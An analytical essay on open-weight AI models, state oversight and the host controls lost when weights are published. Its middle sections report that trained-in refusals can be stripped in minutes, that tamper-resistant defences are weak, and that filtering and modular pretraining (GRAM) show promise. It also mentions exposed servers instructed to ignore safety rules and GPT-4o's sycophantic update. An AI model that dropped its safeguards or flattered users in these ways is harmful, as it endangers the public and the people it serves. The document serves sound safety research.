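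Lessig's example is Netscape, which made an early web browser. The French government wanted the company to change SSL, a protocol that encrypts web traffic, so that French officials could decrypt the traffic. Netscape had by then opened its browser's source code, and reportedly answered that it could do very little, since users could swap the French version for another. Lessig acknowledges that Netscape didn't control the SSL standard in any case, so openness was only one of two obstacles. In his satirical column from the same month, *Memo to the Leviathan* (1999), an adviser tells a government official that the first step towards taming the internet is to kill the open-source movement.

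The argument mostly carries over to open weights. A refusal that a developer trains into a model resembles the French decryption routine, because someone else wants it there and the user may not. But while Lessig's programmers could see the unwanted rule in the source code, nobody can read a rule off trillions of weights. Users can still train a refusal away without knowing where it is, but they can't easily tell what else the developer has put in, such as a backdoor. Open weights are therefore a weaker check on governments than the software Lessig had in mind, although they are about as hard for governments to control.

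Lessig thought governments could regulate far more of what happened online if most people carried digital certificates that proved who they were, even if all the software was open. A year later, in *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace* (2000), he called it dangerous to believe that the internet was unregulable by nature, because companies and governments could add new layers that made people's behaviour traceable.

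His distinction between two kinds of rule explains how this might work. Many drivers want to break the speed limit, but hardly anyone wants to drive on the wrong side of the road, because driving is only possible if everyone keeps to one side. People will likewise accept a certificate if they can't do business without one.

Hadfield's second proposal relies on that kind of incentive. She wants governments to register AI agents, systems that carry out plans on their own by sending emails, signing contracts or running code. Each agent would have a traceable identity and, at least at first, a person or company behind it whom others could sue. The law would require anyone doing business with an agent to check its registration. This would work equally well for agents running on downloaded weights, because the check happens when the agent does business, regardless of where the model runs. It would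 do little about hackers, because they don't need their victims' agreement.

### What states do when they cannot see

French kings governed France, though badly, without knowing how wealthy their subjects were. Southeast Asian rulers who couldn't tax shifting cultivators often captured them instead and marched them down to the valleys. The Thai and Burmese states even tattooed their taxpayers, according to a review of Scott's book on Zomia (La Vie des idées, 2013). In these cases, rulers who lacked information still governed, but more crudely and violently.

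Scott's ideas are perhaps most useful for suggesting that authorities who lose the records that hosts keep may turn to measures that need less information, such as banning whole classes of model or watching everyone who owns powerful chips. Mowshowitz's fear that open weights will lead to mass surveillance fits this pattern.

Scott also argues that the hills stayed free partly because kings left them alone when the labour and grain there were worth less than the expedition to seize them. A government that feared an engineered pandemic would spend far more to find a dangerous model than a king would to seize hill crops. Technology can also make remote places easier for a state to reach. In Statecraft's *The James C. Scott Memorial Episode*, the writer Dan Wang notes Scott's own point that roads and helicopters have opened up much of the old refuge.

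Wang adds that hill farmers grew opium across the region until the 1990s, when governments working with the United Nations eradicated nearly all of it outside Burma's Shan State. He gives no figures, and he says the United States had little success against opium in Afghanistan. Still, states sometimes do exert control over difficult terrain when they care enough about what people grow there.

How easily someone can run a model unnoticed depends on its size. Scott compares crops by how well they suit people evading the state, based on how much work the crops need, where they grow and whether they keep underground. In a similar comparison of AI models, gpt-oss-20b would be close to the sweet potato because it fits on a good home computer. Kimi K3 is more like irrigated rice because both need expensive infrastructure in a fixed place. Governments worry most about the largest models, which are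 also the hardest to run unnoticed.

Misusing a hidden model also has effects that other people can see. The Yomut Turkmen, nomads on the edge of Persia, used their mobility both to escape taxes and to raid farming communities, but the farmers noticed the raids. Similarly, someone who breaks into a computer network leaves traces on the victim's machines, wherever the model ran. Those traces help police after a theft, but detecting misuse afterward is little help if the first visible sign is an epidemic.

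The American government's fight against public encryption shows how control can fail in one place and return in another. According to the investment firm Amplify Partners, the government treated strong encryption as a munition and investigated the programmer Phil Zimmermann for three years after someone put his free encryption program, PGP, on the internet. In 1995 MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book of more than nine hundred pages, which volunteers abroad scanned back into computers. The government dropped the case in early 1996 and soon relaxed its export rules.

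Nobody could recall Bitcoin's software once it was released, but most people wanted to exchange their coins for ordinary money. The exchanges were legible to regulators in a way the technology was not, and they ended up with licences and compliance departments. Inference providers might give regulators a similar way to oversee open-weight models, though only for users who can't or won't run a model themselves.

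The state isn't the only source of rules. The Mises Institute's *James C. Scott*, a review from a libertarian think tank, argues that Scott confuses having no state with having no government. Users of open weights also answer to employers, insurers and the model hubs that store their files. These bodies can set conditions without seeing every machine, but they have little power over someone determined to do harm.

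### What registers protect and what they miss

Scott writes that state simplifications are as vital to people's welfare and freedom as to the plans of a would-be despot. Officials cannot help the poor without knowing who they are, or stop an illness without knowing where it is spreading. In a reply to Scott, *Perhaps Sometimes* (Cato Unbound, 2010), the economist Brad DeLong argues that a state must be able to see society to protect people from "roving bandits or local notables", but that a state that sees society clearly cannot protect them from its own fits of ideological terror.

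Much the same is true of AI. If someone uses a downloaded model to empty a pensioner's bank account, the pensioner needs an authority that can find the thief. Hadfield points out that courts also depend on registration, since a person can sue only a defendant with a name and an address. If open weights keep the state out of people's use of AI, they may also keep it from reaching those who use AI to harm others.

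Registers can also measure the wrong thing. *Seeing Like a State Means Missing What Matters* retells Scott's example of the French tax on doors and windows, which officials could count from the street far more easily than they could measure a house. Peasants responded by building homes with as few windows as possible, which harmed rural health for more than a century.

Training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train a model, is a similar shortcut. The European Union uses it to help decide which models need closer oversight because it is easier to measure than danger. But the released and unrestricted versions of K3.1 Pro differ in hacking skill, even though they presumably took about the same amount of compute to train. Developers can also avoid a compute threshold by distilling a large model into a smaller one that falls below it.

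Hadfield partly anticipates this. Her group set its first threshold just above GPT-4 because the government knew little about models beyond that point, not because it thought danger began there, and it expected to move the threshold. Officials can use a compute threshold like this to decide which models to examine, but they go wrong when they treat it as a measure of risk, as Scott's foresters treated timber as the measure of a forest.

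The comparison with the hills is weakest when it comes to copying. Practical knowledge is local, so a surveyor who has mapped one village knows little about the next. Unaltered copies of a model are identical, so an authority that has tested one copy of Kimi K3 has in effect tested them all. It can also download the model without asking Moonshot, whereas the developer of a hosted model decides what outsiders may examine. Publishing weights therefore makes the original model more legible to the state but makes its users and derivatives less legible.

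A pest that thrives on Norway spruce can spread through the planted forest, which contains nothing else. Thousands of models derived from one base model may likewise share its flaws, and an attacker who finds a trick that works on one could try it on the rest. The industry warned in its open letter that a few closed models would be single points of failure, but open models offer variety only if people build on many different base models.

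The skill of running the models stays local. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the Allen Institute for AI, makes this point to Ball in Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control*. He guesses that turning a two-trillion-parameter open model into a system like Claude might take eighty server nodes costing $100,000 a day, along with the right software and people who know how to set it up. His figure is for a large service, and a single user could manage with much less. But if he is right about the know-how, few people may be able to get the most out of the weights even after a government has lost control of them.

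### The case for staying out of sight

Scott sympathises with the people who fled. For the Karen villagers, a legible life meant an identity card, a registered plot beside an army base and forced labour as porters. The hills gave them a chance to stay free. On this reading of Scott, the lesson for AI is that people need models that no government or company can watch or take away.

Ball gives the modern version in the same conversation with Lambert, recorded early in 2026 on the day OpenAI released GPT-5.4. The Pentagon had just designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and threatened to stop military contractors from doing any business with the company. Taken literally, the threat would have barred Nvidia from selling Anthropic chips and Amazon from selling it computing power. Ball says the government has no such legal power, but he thinks the threat alone would make customers wary of any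 model that a government can reach through its supplier.

He argues that people will depend on advanced AI for their work and speech, and that governments will want to control it for both good and bad reasons. He calls open weights "the insurance policy" in that struggle. He reports that foreign officials already fear that an American president angry with Brazil, for example, might switch off public services there that ran on American-hosted models. Neither he nor Lambert mentions Scott, but this is the same fear that drove Scott's farmers into the hills. The Commerce Department's order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5 later made it somewhat more credible.

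Lessig valued open code for a similar reason. He compared it to the separation of powers, because it limits what a government can do even when the government is sure it is right. He didn't want all software to be open, though, and thought a mixture of open and closed code was healthiest.

This conflicts with the register. Hadfield sees it as an advantage that a government could quickly halt a dangerous model by suspending its registration. Ball fears what an angry president could do with that power. Nobody knows how to ensure that it is used only for good reasons, so the choice depends on whether a model that nobody can stop seems worse than a government that can stop any model it likes. People in countries with independent courts may reasonably answer differently from people in countries without them.

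Scott's history also suggests that heavy-handed control drives people away. In the early nineteenth century, the Burmese king Bò-daw-hpaya demanded so much tax and labour for his wars and pagodas that many of his subjects abandoned their rice fields and took up shifting cultivation. Amplify Partners argues that the United States had a similar effect when it used its control of payment systems so freely that other countries began to build their own. A government that often interrupted hosted models could likewise push law-abiding users towards downloads and lose the records it had. Hugging Face made that switch in July, though because the safeguards on hosted models hindered its investigation, not because of government interruptions.

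Open weights give less independence than the hills did. Hill farmers grew most of their own food, whereas hardly anyone who downloads a frontier model could train the next one. They keep the model they have but depend on a company to publish its replacement. Ball admits that nobody can count on companies to keep doing this out of goodwill. He expects open models to do badly over the next five years and well in the long run, although he thinks a world in which AI models become cheap commodities would be bleak.

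People might also want to escape powers other than the state. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* notes that *Seeing Like a State* found unexpected admirers among market liberals. But Scott says in the book that he isn't arguing for unrestrained markets, and that large corporations simplify and standardise the world as thoroughly as governments do. Someone who switches from Claude to Kimi K3 no longer needs Anthropic's permission, but still depends on Moonshot for the next version and probably on Nvidia for chips.

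Published weights are also available to the state that people hope to escape. Lambert mentions the worry that the Pentagon could take an open model and use it for any purpose. A hosting company can refuse a government customer, even if the consequences for the company are severe, but once the weights are public, the government doesn't need a company's consent to use the model.

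## What control is lost when weights are published?

A model's host can refuse customers, monitor use, limit how fast people send requests, suspend accounts, update safeguards, investigate abuse and withdraw the model. It loses some of these powers over a downloaded copy and keeps others only in a weaker form that works if the user cooperates.

### The host's powers after a download

Anthropic can notice if a Claude customer sends hundreds of questions about one hospital's network, but Moonshot can't see the same questions when someone puts them to Kimi K3 on their own machines. Filters that screen requests and replies are also hard to keep in place. A developer can publish a filter alongside its weights, as Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia have done. A bank that wants a well-behaved assistant will leave the filter on, but a criminal won't. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*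 (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls such tools valuable but points out that anyone who has the model can easily disable them.

A limit on requests slows down anyone who wants to probe thousands of networks or try thousands of wordings to get past a refusal. Someone running a downloaded copy is limited only by their hardware. Few people can afford the hardware to run many copies of a model as large as Kimi K3 at once, but this doesn't stop a dangerous user who has the money.

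Moonshot can close an account on its own service, but the user can then download the model or buy access from an inference provider, which would have to detect the misuse itself. Moonshot can also publish a version with better safeguards. Many businesses would probably switch to it, but anyone who preferred the old version could keep it.

Investigators lose the host's logs and may also struggle to find out who made the model they are looking at. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models are often modified and redistributed several times, sometimes in different countries, and that anyone involved could have introduced the harmful behaviour. With a hosted model, investigators can usually start with one company.

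Users can still tamper with a model that its developer hosts. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed a closed model's protections through the developer's fine-tuning service. They argue that a provider can detect such an attack and revoke access to the altered model, whereas nobody can do either for a model on a private machine.

### Why OpenAI could withdraw one model but not another

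In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to an earlier version, which didn't require users to do anything.

OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released that August. If evaluators found a similar fault in it, OpenAI could warn users, publish a corrected version and ask Hugging Face to take down the old one. Casper and colleagues accept that withdrawing a model from such services can make it much less accessible, but say there is no reliable way to stop people using and sharing the copies they have. They report that people were downloading gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face more than three million times a month, though this doesn't show how many copies exist, since one user may download the same files many times.

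The comparison shows a difference in what OpenAI could do about a fault, but it does not show that gpt-oss-120b has one. This difference makes the time before publication especially valuable, because it is the developer's last chance to fix a fault for everyone. Moonshot, for example, could still have changed or withdrawn K3.1 Pro during the twelve days when it was available only on the company's servers.

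Testing before release can't remove the problem entirely. People keep inventing ways to alter models, so a model that withstands every known attack on the day of its release may fail against one devised a year later. A host can respond to a new attack by changing its safeguards, but a developer that has published its weights has to rely on the original ones.

### How long trained-in refusals last

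Once the host's controls are gone, the main protection left is whatever the developer trained into the weights. Usually this means refusals, which a model learns from examples of harmful requests and suitable replies.

On 25 May 2026 the Financial Times and Alice, an AI safety research group, published a test of how well such refusals last. They used a free tool on open-weight models including Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.3. According to the law firm Akerman, the tool removed the models' safety protections in under ten minutes on a standard laptop. *Researchers Strip AI Guardrails From Google, Meta Models in Minutes* (Curry, 2026) reports that the altered models then answered requests for help with bioweapons and card-stealing malware, and requests for stories depicting the sexual abuse of children.

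This is strong evidence that the refusals were easy to remove, but weaker evidence that the altered models were dangerous, because a model can agree to help with a weapon and still give useless advice. Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 were also well behind the frontier by then. K3.1 Pro's files are too large to fit on an ordinary laptop, so altering it would presumably take far more hardware. But only one person has to alter it, because everyone else can download the altered version.

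Many people have already published such results. Akerman reports that the tool's creator claims people have used it to make more than 3,500 modified models, with 13 million downloads in total. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face hosts thousands of models whose safeguards people have deliberately removed, including hundreds made from gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues add that model hubs can struggle to identify and remove models that break their rules.

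Earlier experiments had similar results. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing, and others who needed only about a hundred examples. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident, since fine-tuning on even harmless data can erode them. For example, a hospital that adapts a model to write medical notes might make it less safe.

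A small amount of further training can remove a model's refusals, because the knowledge they were meant to withhold is still in the weights. Most of a model's training teaches it about the world, and only a small part teaches it to decline certain requests. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes an earlier description of fine-tuning as a "wrapper" around capabilities that remain largely unchanged.

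### Training a model to resist tampering

Some researchers have tried to make a model's safeguards harder to remove. One approach simulates an attacker's changes to the model during training and rewards the model for staying safe despite them. Another, called circuit breaking, uses training to change the internal activity that dangerous text produces while keeping the activity for ordinary text the same. If this works, the model can't process a dangerous request properly even when it no longer refuses.

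People who invent defences against hostile fine-tuning often report that their methods survive thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. Casper and colleagues report that when other researchers attack the defences, the best ones last for only several hundred steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one update of the weights. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

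O'Brien and colleagues also found that circuit breaking quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned a protected model on ordinary encyclopedia text. A business adapting the model for an innocent purpose could therefore remove this kind of safeguard and never find out.

### Leaving the dangerous material out

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering its training data. They used an existing model to extract key terms from 24,453 scientific documents related to biological threats, then searched the training data for those terms. Any document that contained at least two went to a small classifier, a program that judged whether the text was about the unwanted subject. More than 90% of the documents never went to the classifier, which needed less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model. In their strictest version, the researchers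 skipped the classifier and discarded every document the word search had flagged, about 8% of the main training set.

Researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of a dataset. To avoid working with hazardous information, they tested the models' knowledge of related but fairly harmless biology. The filtered models did much worse on these questions than the unfiltered one, but about as well on general tests.

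Measuring what the filtered models didn't know was difficult. On the original four-choice test, picking the longest answer every time scored 46%, when random guessing should score 25%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and scored each possible answer separately so that the model couldn't compare them. On this harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

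The researchers then retrained the models on text about the missing subject. The filtered models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what defences added after training had withstood. The attack still took little computing power, about 17 hours on two data-centre chips. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone able to run a hundred steps could almost certainly run thousands more.

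O'Brien and colleagues think finding the right text would be the harder task. When a model has merely learned to refuse, the knowledge is still in its weights and an attacker has to revive it. A model that never learned the subject has to be taught, and the attacker must first collect enough good material. The data and tests they borrowed had cost more than $200,000 to make, and they suggest that a real attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help. Someone with access to such experts would presumably need the model less. But in a later paper, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle the data would be.

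Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that a user supplies. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer easily after reading a short scientific abstract. Their filtered models did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the researchers combined it with filtering, but no model resisted an attacker who both retrained it and supplied the documents.

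This may matter less than it seems, because someone who has found the right document can read it without a model. A model that finds and explains documents its user would have missed is more worrying. But human experts search better than novices, so a model that knows nothing about a subject may also search badly. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching a model false facts about biological threats, hoping this would protect it better than leaving it ignorant. The training often improved the model's scores instead. They suspect that the fake documents made the model familiar enough with biology to guess well, and that the errors were too inconsistent for it to form a coherent false belief.

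These results come from models that had roughly 1/400 as many parameters as Kimi K3 and lacked the further training that turns a language model into a useful assistant. According to Casper and colleagues, OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss, a much stronger model, found one form of filtering ineffective, so whether filtering works may depend heavily on the details.

### Confining dangerous knowledge to a removable part

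A model trained on filtered data also lacks the removed knowledge when a vaccine researcher needs it. A developer could train a second model on the full data for trusted users, but few could afford to train a frontier model twice. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to get both versions from a single training run. Most of the team works at AE Studio, an AI company that did the research with Anthropic.

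Their method, called GRAM, adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of the model. With four subjects, a layer computes:

output = C(h) + m₁E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + m₃E₃(h) + m₄E₄(h)

Here h is the list of numbers entering the layer, C is the general part of the layer and each E is a module. Each m is a switch that is 1 when its module is on and 0 when it is off. When the model trains on virology papers, it uses both its general weights and the virology module to predict the text. The training software always updates the module but often leaves the general weights unchanged, so most of the knowledge collects in the module. A developer can later delete the module and much of the knowledge with it. Four switches allow sixteen combinations, and producing the equivalent sixteen models with ordinary filtering would take sixteen training runs.

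The researchers first tried this with a tiny model on two million synthetic children's stories, treating four of the 48 topics as sensitive. They compared the result with an ordinary model trained on all the stories. A score of 0.6 on a topic means that the model predicts those stories only as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training. With the module for alien encounters switched on, GRAM scored 0.99 on that topic. On stories about deadlines, whose module was off, it scored 0.61, close to the 0.65 of a model trained without deadline stories.

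Roland and colleagues trained a model with 800 million parameters on web pages, code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. They report in their summary that deleting a module worked nearly as well as leaving the subject out of the training data. The deletion also resisted retraining about as well, whereas a method that tried to erase the knowledge after training failed almost completely.

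But the retraining test was much easier than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, using about half a million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth as many. Roland and colleagues say that this represents a limited attacker and that more retraining would probably restore some of the knowledge, even in a model trained on filtered data.

GRAM did better than filtering when the researchers removed the labels from half the training data. Missing labels are a realistic problem for frontier developers, since nobody can accurately label trillions of tokens. Filtering misses unlabelled virology text, so the model trains on it as usual. GRAM trains on that text with every module switched on, and the virology module learns much of the content.

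The method also worked as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The larger the model, the further it fell behind an ordinary model of the same size on the deleted subject. But larger models were still better at that subject in absolute terms, so a large model may know more about it after the deletion than a small, unrestricted model does.

In Anthropic's July statement, Amodei cited this research as a promising way to make open-weight models safer. A developer could publish a model without its virology module and offer the full version to approved laboratories on its own servers. The developer would have to delete the module before publication, because a user with the weights could switch a disabled module back on.

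For now this is only a possibility. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the results as preliminary, and the company has not used GRAM in any Claude model. The experiments measured how well the models predicted text, which is only a rough guide to whether they could help someone carry out an attack. The researchers have not yet worked out how to train a GRAM model to follow instructions.

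### When the dangerous skill is also the useful one

Filtering and GRAM both depend on separating dangerous knowledge from everything else. That seems feasible for specialised virology, because most people who use a model to write emails or computer programs don't need it. Hacking knowledge is harder to separate, because a programmer who repairs a security flaw has to recognise it and understand how an attacker could use it, and a model learns much of this from ordinary code.

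Moonshot trained K3.1 Pro without cybersecurity data, for example, but the model still scored about nine-tenths as high as the unrestricted version on the company's internal cyber test. Moonshot might have filtered the data badly, and outsiders can't check its test. But the result is what one would expect if most hacking ability comes from general programming skill, which Moonshot can hardly remove from a model it sells largely for programming.

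GRAM doesn't clearly solve this problem. Its cybersecurity module learned from research papers, while the general part of the model kept learning from ordinary code. Deleting the module made the model worse at predicting such papers, but the experiment didn't test whether the model also became worse at breaking into computers. Anthropic acknowledges that some dangerous abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them.

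Filtering also seems to work poorly against bad behaviour that requires little knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which models trained without toxic or otherwise harmful text were sometimes easier to trick than models trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to help criminals from almost anywhere. A model may even need to see harmful behaviour in training to recognise and avoid it.

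This pattern partly favours governments, because filtering looks most promising for biology, where prevention matters most, and least promising for hacking, which police can often investigate afterwards. But the evidence on biology comes from testing small models with harmless substitute questions, so relying on filtering alone for a frontier model would be reckless.

### Sixteen unsolved problems

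Casper and colleagues list sixteen technical problems that make open-weight models hard to manage, and group them by stage of a model's life. The team of 22 includes researchers from universities, Hugging Face and the UK AI Security Institute.

| Stage | What researchers still need to work out |
|---|---|
| Training data | Which harms filtering can prevent; how to filter across languages, images and larger models; whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data |
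| Training methods | How to make models forget in a way that survives tampering; how to plant false beliefs without side effects; how to stop models using harmful information that they retrieve |
| Testing | How to set common standards; which alterations to test for the worst case; how to find the most important attacks and defences; how to test thousands of models |
| Staged release | Whether attackers can rebuild parts of a model that the developer withholds; how to make split models cheap and fast; whether locked hardware or encryption is practical |
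| Tracing | How to make hidden marks that survive alteration; how to work out the ancestry of models on a large scale; how to prove how a developer trained a model |

The testing problems matter most for a law that requires durable safeguards. An authority would need to know how much tampering a model must withstand, but researchers don't agree on whether to measure it in steps, tokens, computing power or effort. They have also studied fine-tuning far more than other ways of altering a model, such as merging it with another, so two models that pass the same fine-tuning test could differ greatly in how well they resist other changes. Casper and colleagues worry that developers might add superficial safeguards just to do well on whatever test becomes standard.

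Staged release might preserve some of the host's control. A developer could publish most of a model but keep a few layers on its own servers, so nobody could run the whole model without them. But attackers can already reconstruct small hidden portions fairly easily, and exchanging data with the servers for every token makes the model slow. A developer could also publish an encrypted model that works only with its help, but current methods can handle only tens of millions of parameters, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. A model that needs the developer's permission to run also isn't open-weight in the usual sense, so Casper and colleagues see these methods as temporary steps before full release.

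Even a successful safeguard would only raise the cost of misuse. Casper and colleagues say that anyone can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning and data, so developers can at best make harmful changes burdensome enough to deter people. An extra $50,000 would probably deter most fraudsters, but not a hostile government. Today's costs are far lower, since thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

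Few developers have reported trying to make their models' safeguards harder to remove. Casper and colleagues examined the technical documents for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025. The developers of six families mentioned some form of safe data selection, but none mentioned training against tampering, and only OpenAI, with gpt-oss, reported testing how its model behaved after malicious fine-tuning. Some developers may have done more than they disclosed, but Casper and colleagues think companies have little incentive to invest in safeguards that a determined user can eventually remove.

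## Can authorities see who runs open-weight models, and can outsiders see into them?

Authorities have more reason to find out who is running a model when users can remove its safeguards. A company that hosts a model can start from its list of accounts, but nobody keeps such a list for downloaded copies. Researchers have looked for users in download counts, paid traffic, internet scans and published code, but each method misses a different group. Publishing the weights also lets outsiders examine the model itself, which a host can prevent by keeping the weights private.

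### What download counts show

Hugging Face's public download counts rise each time software requests a model's files. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 leading open-weight language models and put their downloads between November 2023 and March 2026 at 2.04 billion. Chinese models accounted for 1.15 billion of these and American models for 723 million. Lambert and Brand also give a total of over 3 billion for the same period, perhaps because it includes spikes they later filtered out.

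These download totals are a poor measure of how many people use a model. A company could download Kimi K3 once, copy it to hundreds of servers and sell access to a million customers, and the count would rise by one. An automatic software test might download the same small model every night without using it for anything else. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, give the example of vLLM, a program for running language models, which downloads an old model called OPT-125M as part of its routine tests.

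Longpre and colleagues used Hugging Face's internal logs to count at most one download per user per day. They also dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads. This left 851,000 models of every kind, including image generators, with 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. This download total is close to Lambert and Brand's for 1,500 language models, partly because downloads grew very fast after August 2025 and the two teams counted differently.

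Hugging Face can use its logs to tell users apart to some extent, so an authority could ask it who downloaded a model. But people can also get models from other hubs, such as ModelScope, or from each other. Many download versions that volunteers have compressed and repackaged. Longpre and colleagues found that one such group, lmstudio-community, accounted for 16% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. The original developer may not know how many people have its model.

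### What inference providers can see

People who rent a model leave a better record. OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes customers' requests to hundreds of models run by more than 60 companies. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analyzed OpenRouter records covering more than 100 trillion tokens and found that open-weight models handled about a third of the traffic by late 2025. The team works for OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, so it may be inclined to think the platform's customers are typical.

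The records show the model, the time, the number of tokens and where the customer's account is billed, but not the text. OpenRouter separately uses an automatic classifier to sort about 0.25% of prompts, all from customers who have agreed to it, into subjects such as programming and role-play. An authority could use records like these to find out which accounts used a particular model, but not which customer was writing malware. An inference provider could monitor its customers as closely as Anthropic does, but the release of a model's weights doesn't require it to.

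By July 2026, the five most used models on OpenRouter were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). In his Fortune commentary *The AI 'death zone' is here*, Minevich (2026) puts the Chinese share at more than 60% of over 20 trillion tokens a week. His figure counts Chinese models, so it isn't quite the open-weight share.

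Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter's data on model use because they thought it covered too limited a range of models and customers, and gave too much weight to models people couldn't buy access to elsewhere. The data leave out businesses that run Qwen on their own machines or buy Claude directly from Anthropic. Lambert and Brand are less worried because they find that the available measures of use broadly agree with one another.

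Qwen is far ahead in downloads, with 942 million by March, but DeepSeek leads among open-weight models on OpenRouter. Lambert and Brand explain that Qwen's downloads come largely from its small models, while DeepSeek publishes the most used large ones. About three-quarters of the downloads they tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. It seems people tend to download small models and rent large ones. If so, many users of the most capable open-weight models still deal with a company that knows their account and payment details.

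### Servers left open to the internet

Some people who run models privately accidentally make themselves visible to outsiders. Ollama, a popular free program for running models on one's own hardware, by default accepts requests only from the computer it is installed on. But users often change this so they can reach it from elsewhere, and one common way of installing it opens it up from the start. It doesn't require a password, so anyone who finds an open server can list the models on it.

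In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for such servers every day for a year, trying every address in IPv4, the older of the internet's two addressing systems. They found servers at 152,137 addresses over the year, but at only 16,059 on the last day, in February 2026. About a quarter of the addresses appeared on only one day, and half appeared on five days or fewer. Some of these probably belonged to machines already counted under another address. According to SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a similar search with the scanning company Censys found 175,108 servers in 130 countries over 293 days.

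SentinelLABS couldn't determine the network type of 16% to 19% of the servers, and warns that authorities often can't identify who is responsible for one. That may be too pessimistic, since Xu and colleagues matched more than 99% of their addresses to a network operator. Ten cloud and hosting companies accounted for 47% of the observations, and such companies generally know who is paying them. A scan can't reveal a customer's name, but police can often get it from the network operator with a court order. That order may have no force abroad, which is the harder problem. China had 29% of the observations and the United States 22%, so either government would need foreign help to trace most of the servers.

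Most of the models on these servers were small. SmolLM2, the model Xu and colleagues saw most often, had only 135 million parameters. SentinelLABS found that the most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, with such models appearing on 26% of servers. It also found at least 201 servers whose standing instructions told the model to ignore its safety rules. There may have been many more, because SentinelLABS could read the instructions on only some servers.

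Neither search found a model like Kimi K3, but both ended before its release. A company running such a large model would probably use other software and require a password. The searches mostly find careless people, and a careful criminal could avoid detection by keeping Ollama's default setting.

Xu and colleagues also checked whether people fixed known security flaws in their servers. For each of five flaws in Ollama, they identified the addresses running versions that still had it. By the end of the study, between 0.43% and 2.90% of those addresses were running a repaired version. Many of the others had disappeared. The flaws were in the program, not the models, and people who leave a server open are probably worse than average at maintaining it. Still, the result suggests that a developer who publishes a safer version of a model can't rely on private users to install it.

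### Following licences and family trees

An authority that can't find a model's users might try to follow the paperwork from the model to the products people build with it. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, did this with 9,112 of Hugging Face's more popular models. They searched GitHub, the main site for sharing code, for Python programs that mentioned one of the models, then checked whether each program actually used it. This gave them 136,375 projects.

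One audit found that in 35.5% of the links it traced from a model to an application, the application's licence dropped the model's restrictions. Licences written specially for AI, which often forbid particular uses, survived in only 0.4% of cases. Another audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), found that only 5.75% of links from a model to an application kept the model's legal notices. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), a study of 1.86 million models, found that licences also tend to become less restrictive at an earlier stage, as people fine-tune one model from another, while the documentation gets shorter.

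Most of these programmers probably never read the licence, so a missing notice doesn't mean that anyone is misusing a model. But these audits cover code that people chose to make public, and the documentation in private systems is probably worse. An official examining an application often can't tell from its documents which model it uses or what the model's developer prohibited.

The weights can provide some of the missing evidence. Casper and colleagues report that statistical tests can tell, with fairly little computation, whether two models were trained independently. But comparing all the models on Hugging Face would take millions of tests, and users may upload thousands of new models in a day. Existing methods also work less well when someone has merged several models or distilled one into another. Developers can plant hidden marks in a model to make it easier to recognise, but fine-tuning,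 merging or compressing the model can make these marks undetectable.

These tests would help police who had seized a suspect's computer and wanted to know whether the model on it came from Kimi K3, but not police who had only a piece of malware and no suspect. Marks in a model's output could in principle help, and a host can add them to everything its model produces. But Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that someone running a model privately can leave them out. Several of the contributors work for Z.AI, which publishes the GLM models, so they are acknowledging a limitation that applies to their own company's products.

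### How much hardware a hidden copy needs

Running a model quickly requires enough fast memory to hold all its weights. If a model has N parameters and stores each in b bits, the weights occupy:

memory in bytes = N × b / 8

For Kimi K3 at four bits, this comes to 1,400 gigabytes. A common type of data-centre accelerator, a chip designed for this kind of calculation, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so K3 needs at least 18 of these chips.

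| Model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | Minimum number of 80 GB accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 18 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion | 1,200 GB | 15 |
| Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 550 GB | 7 |
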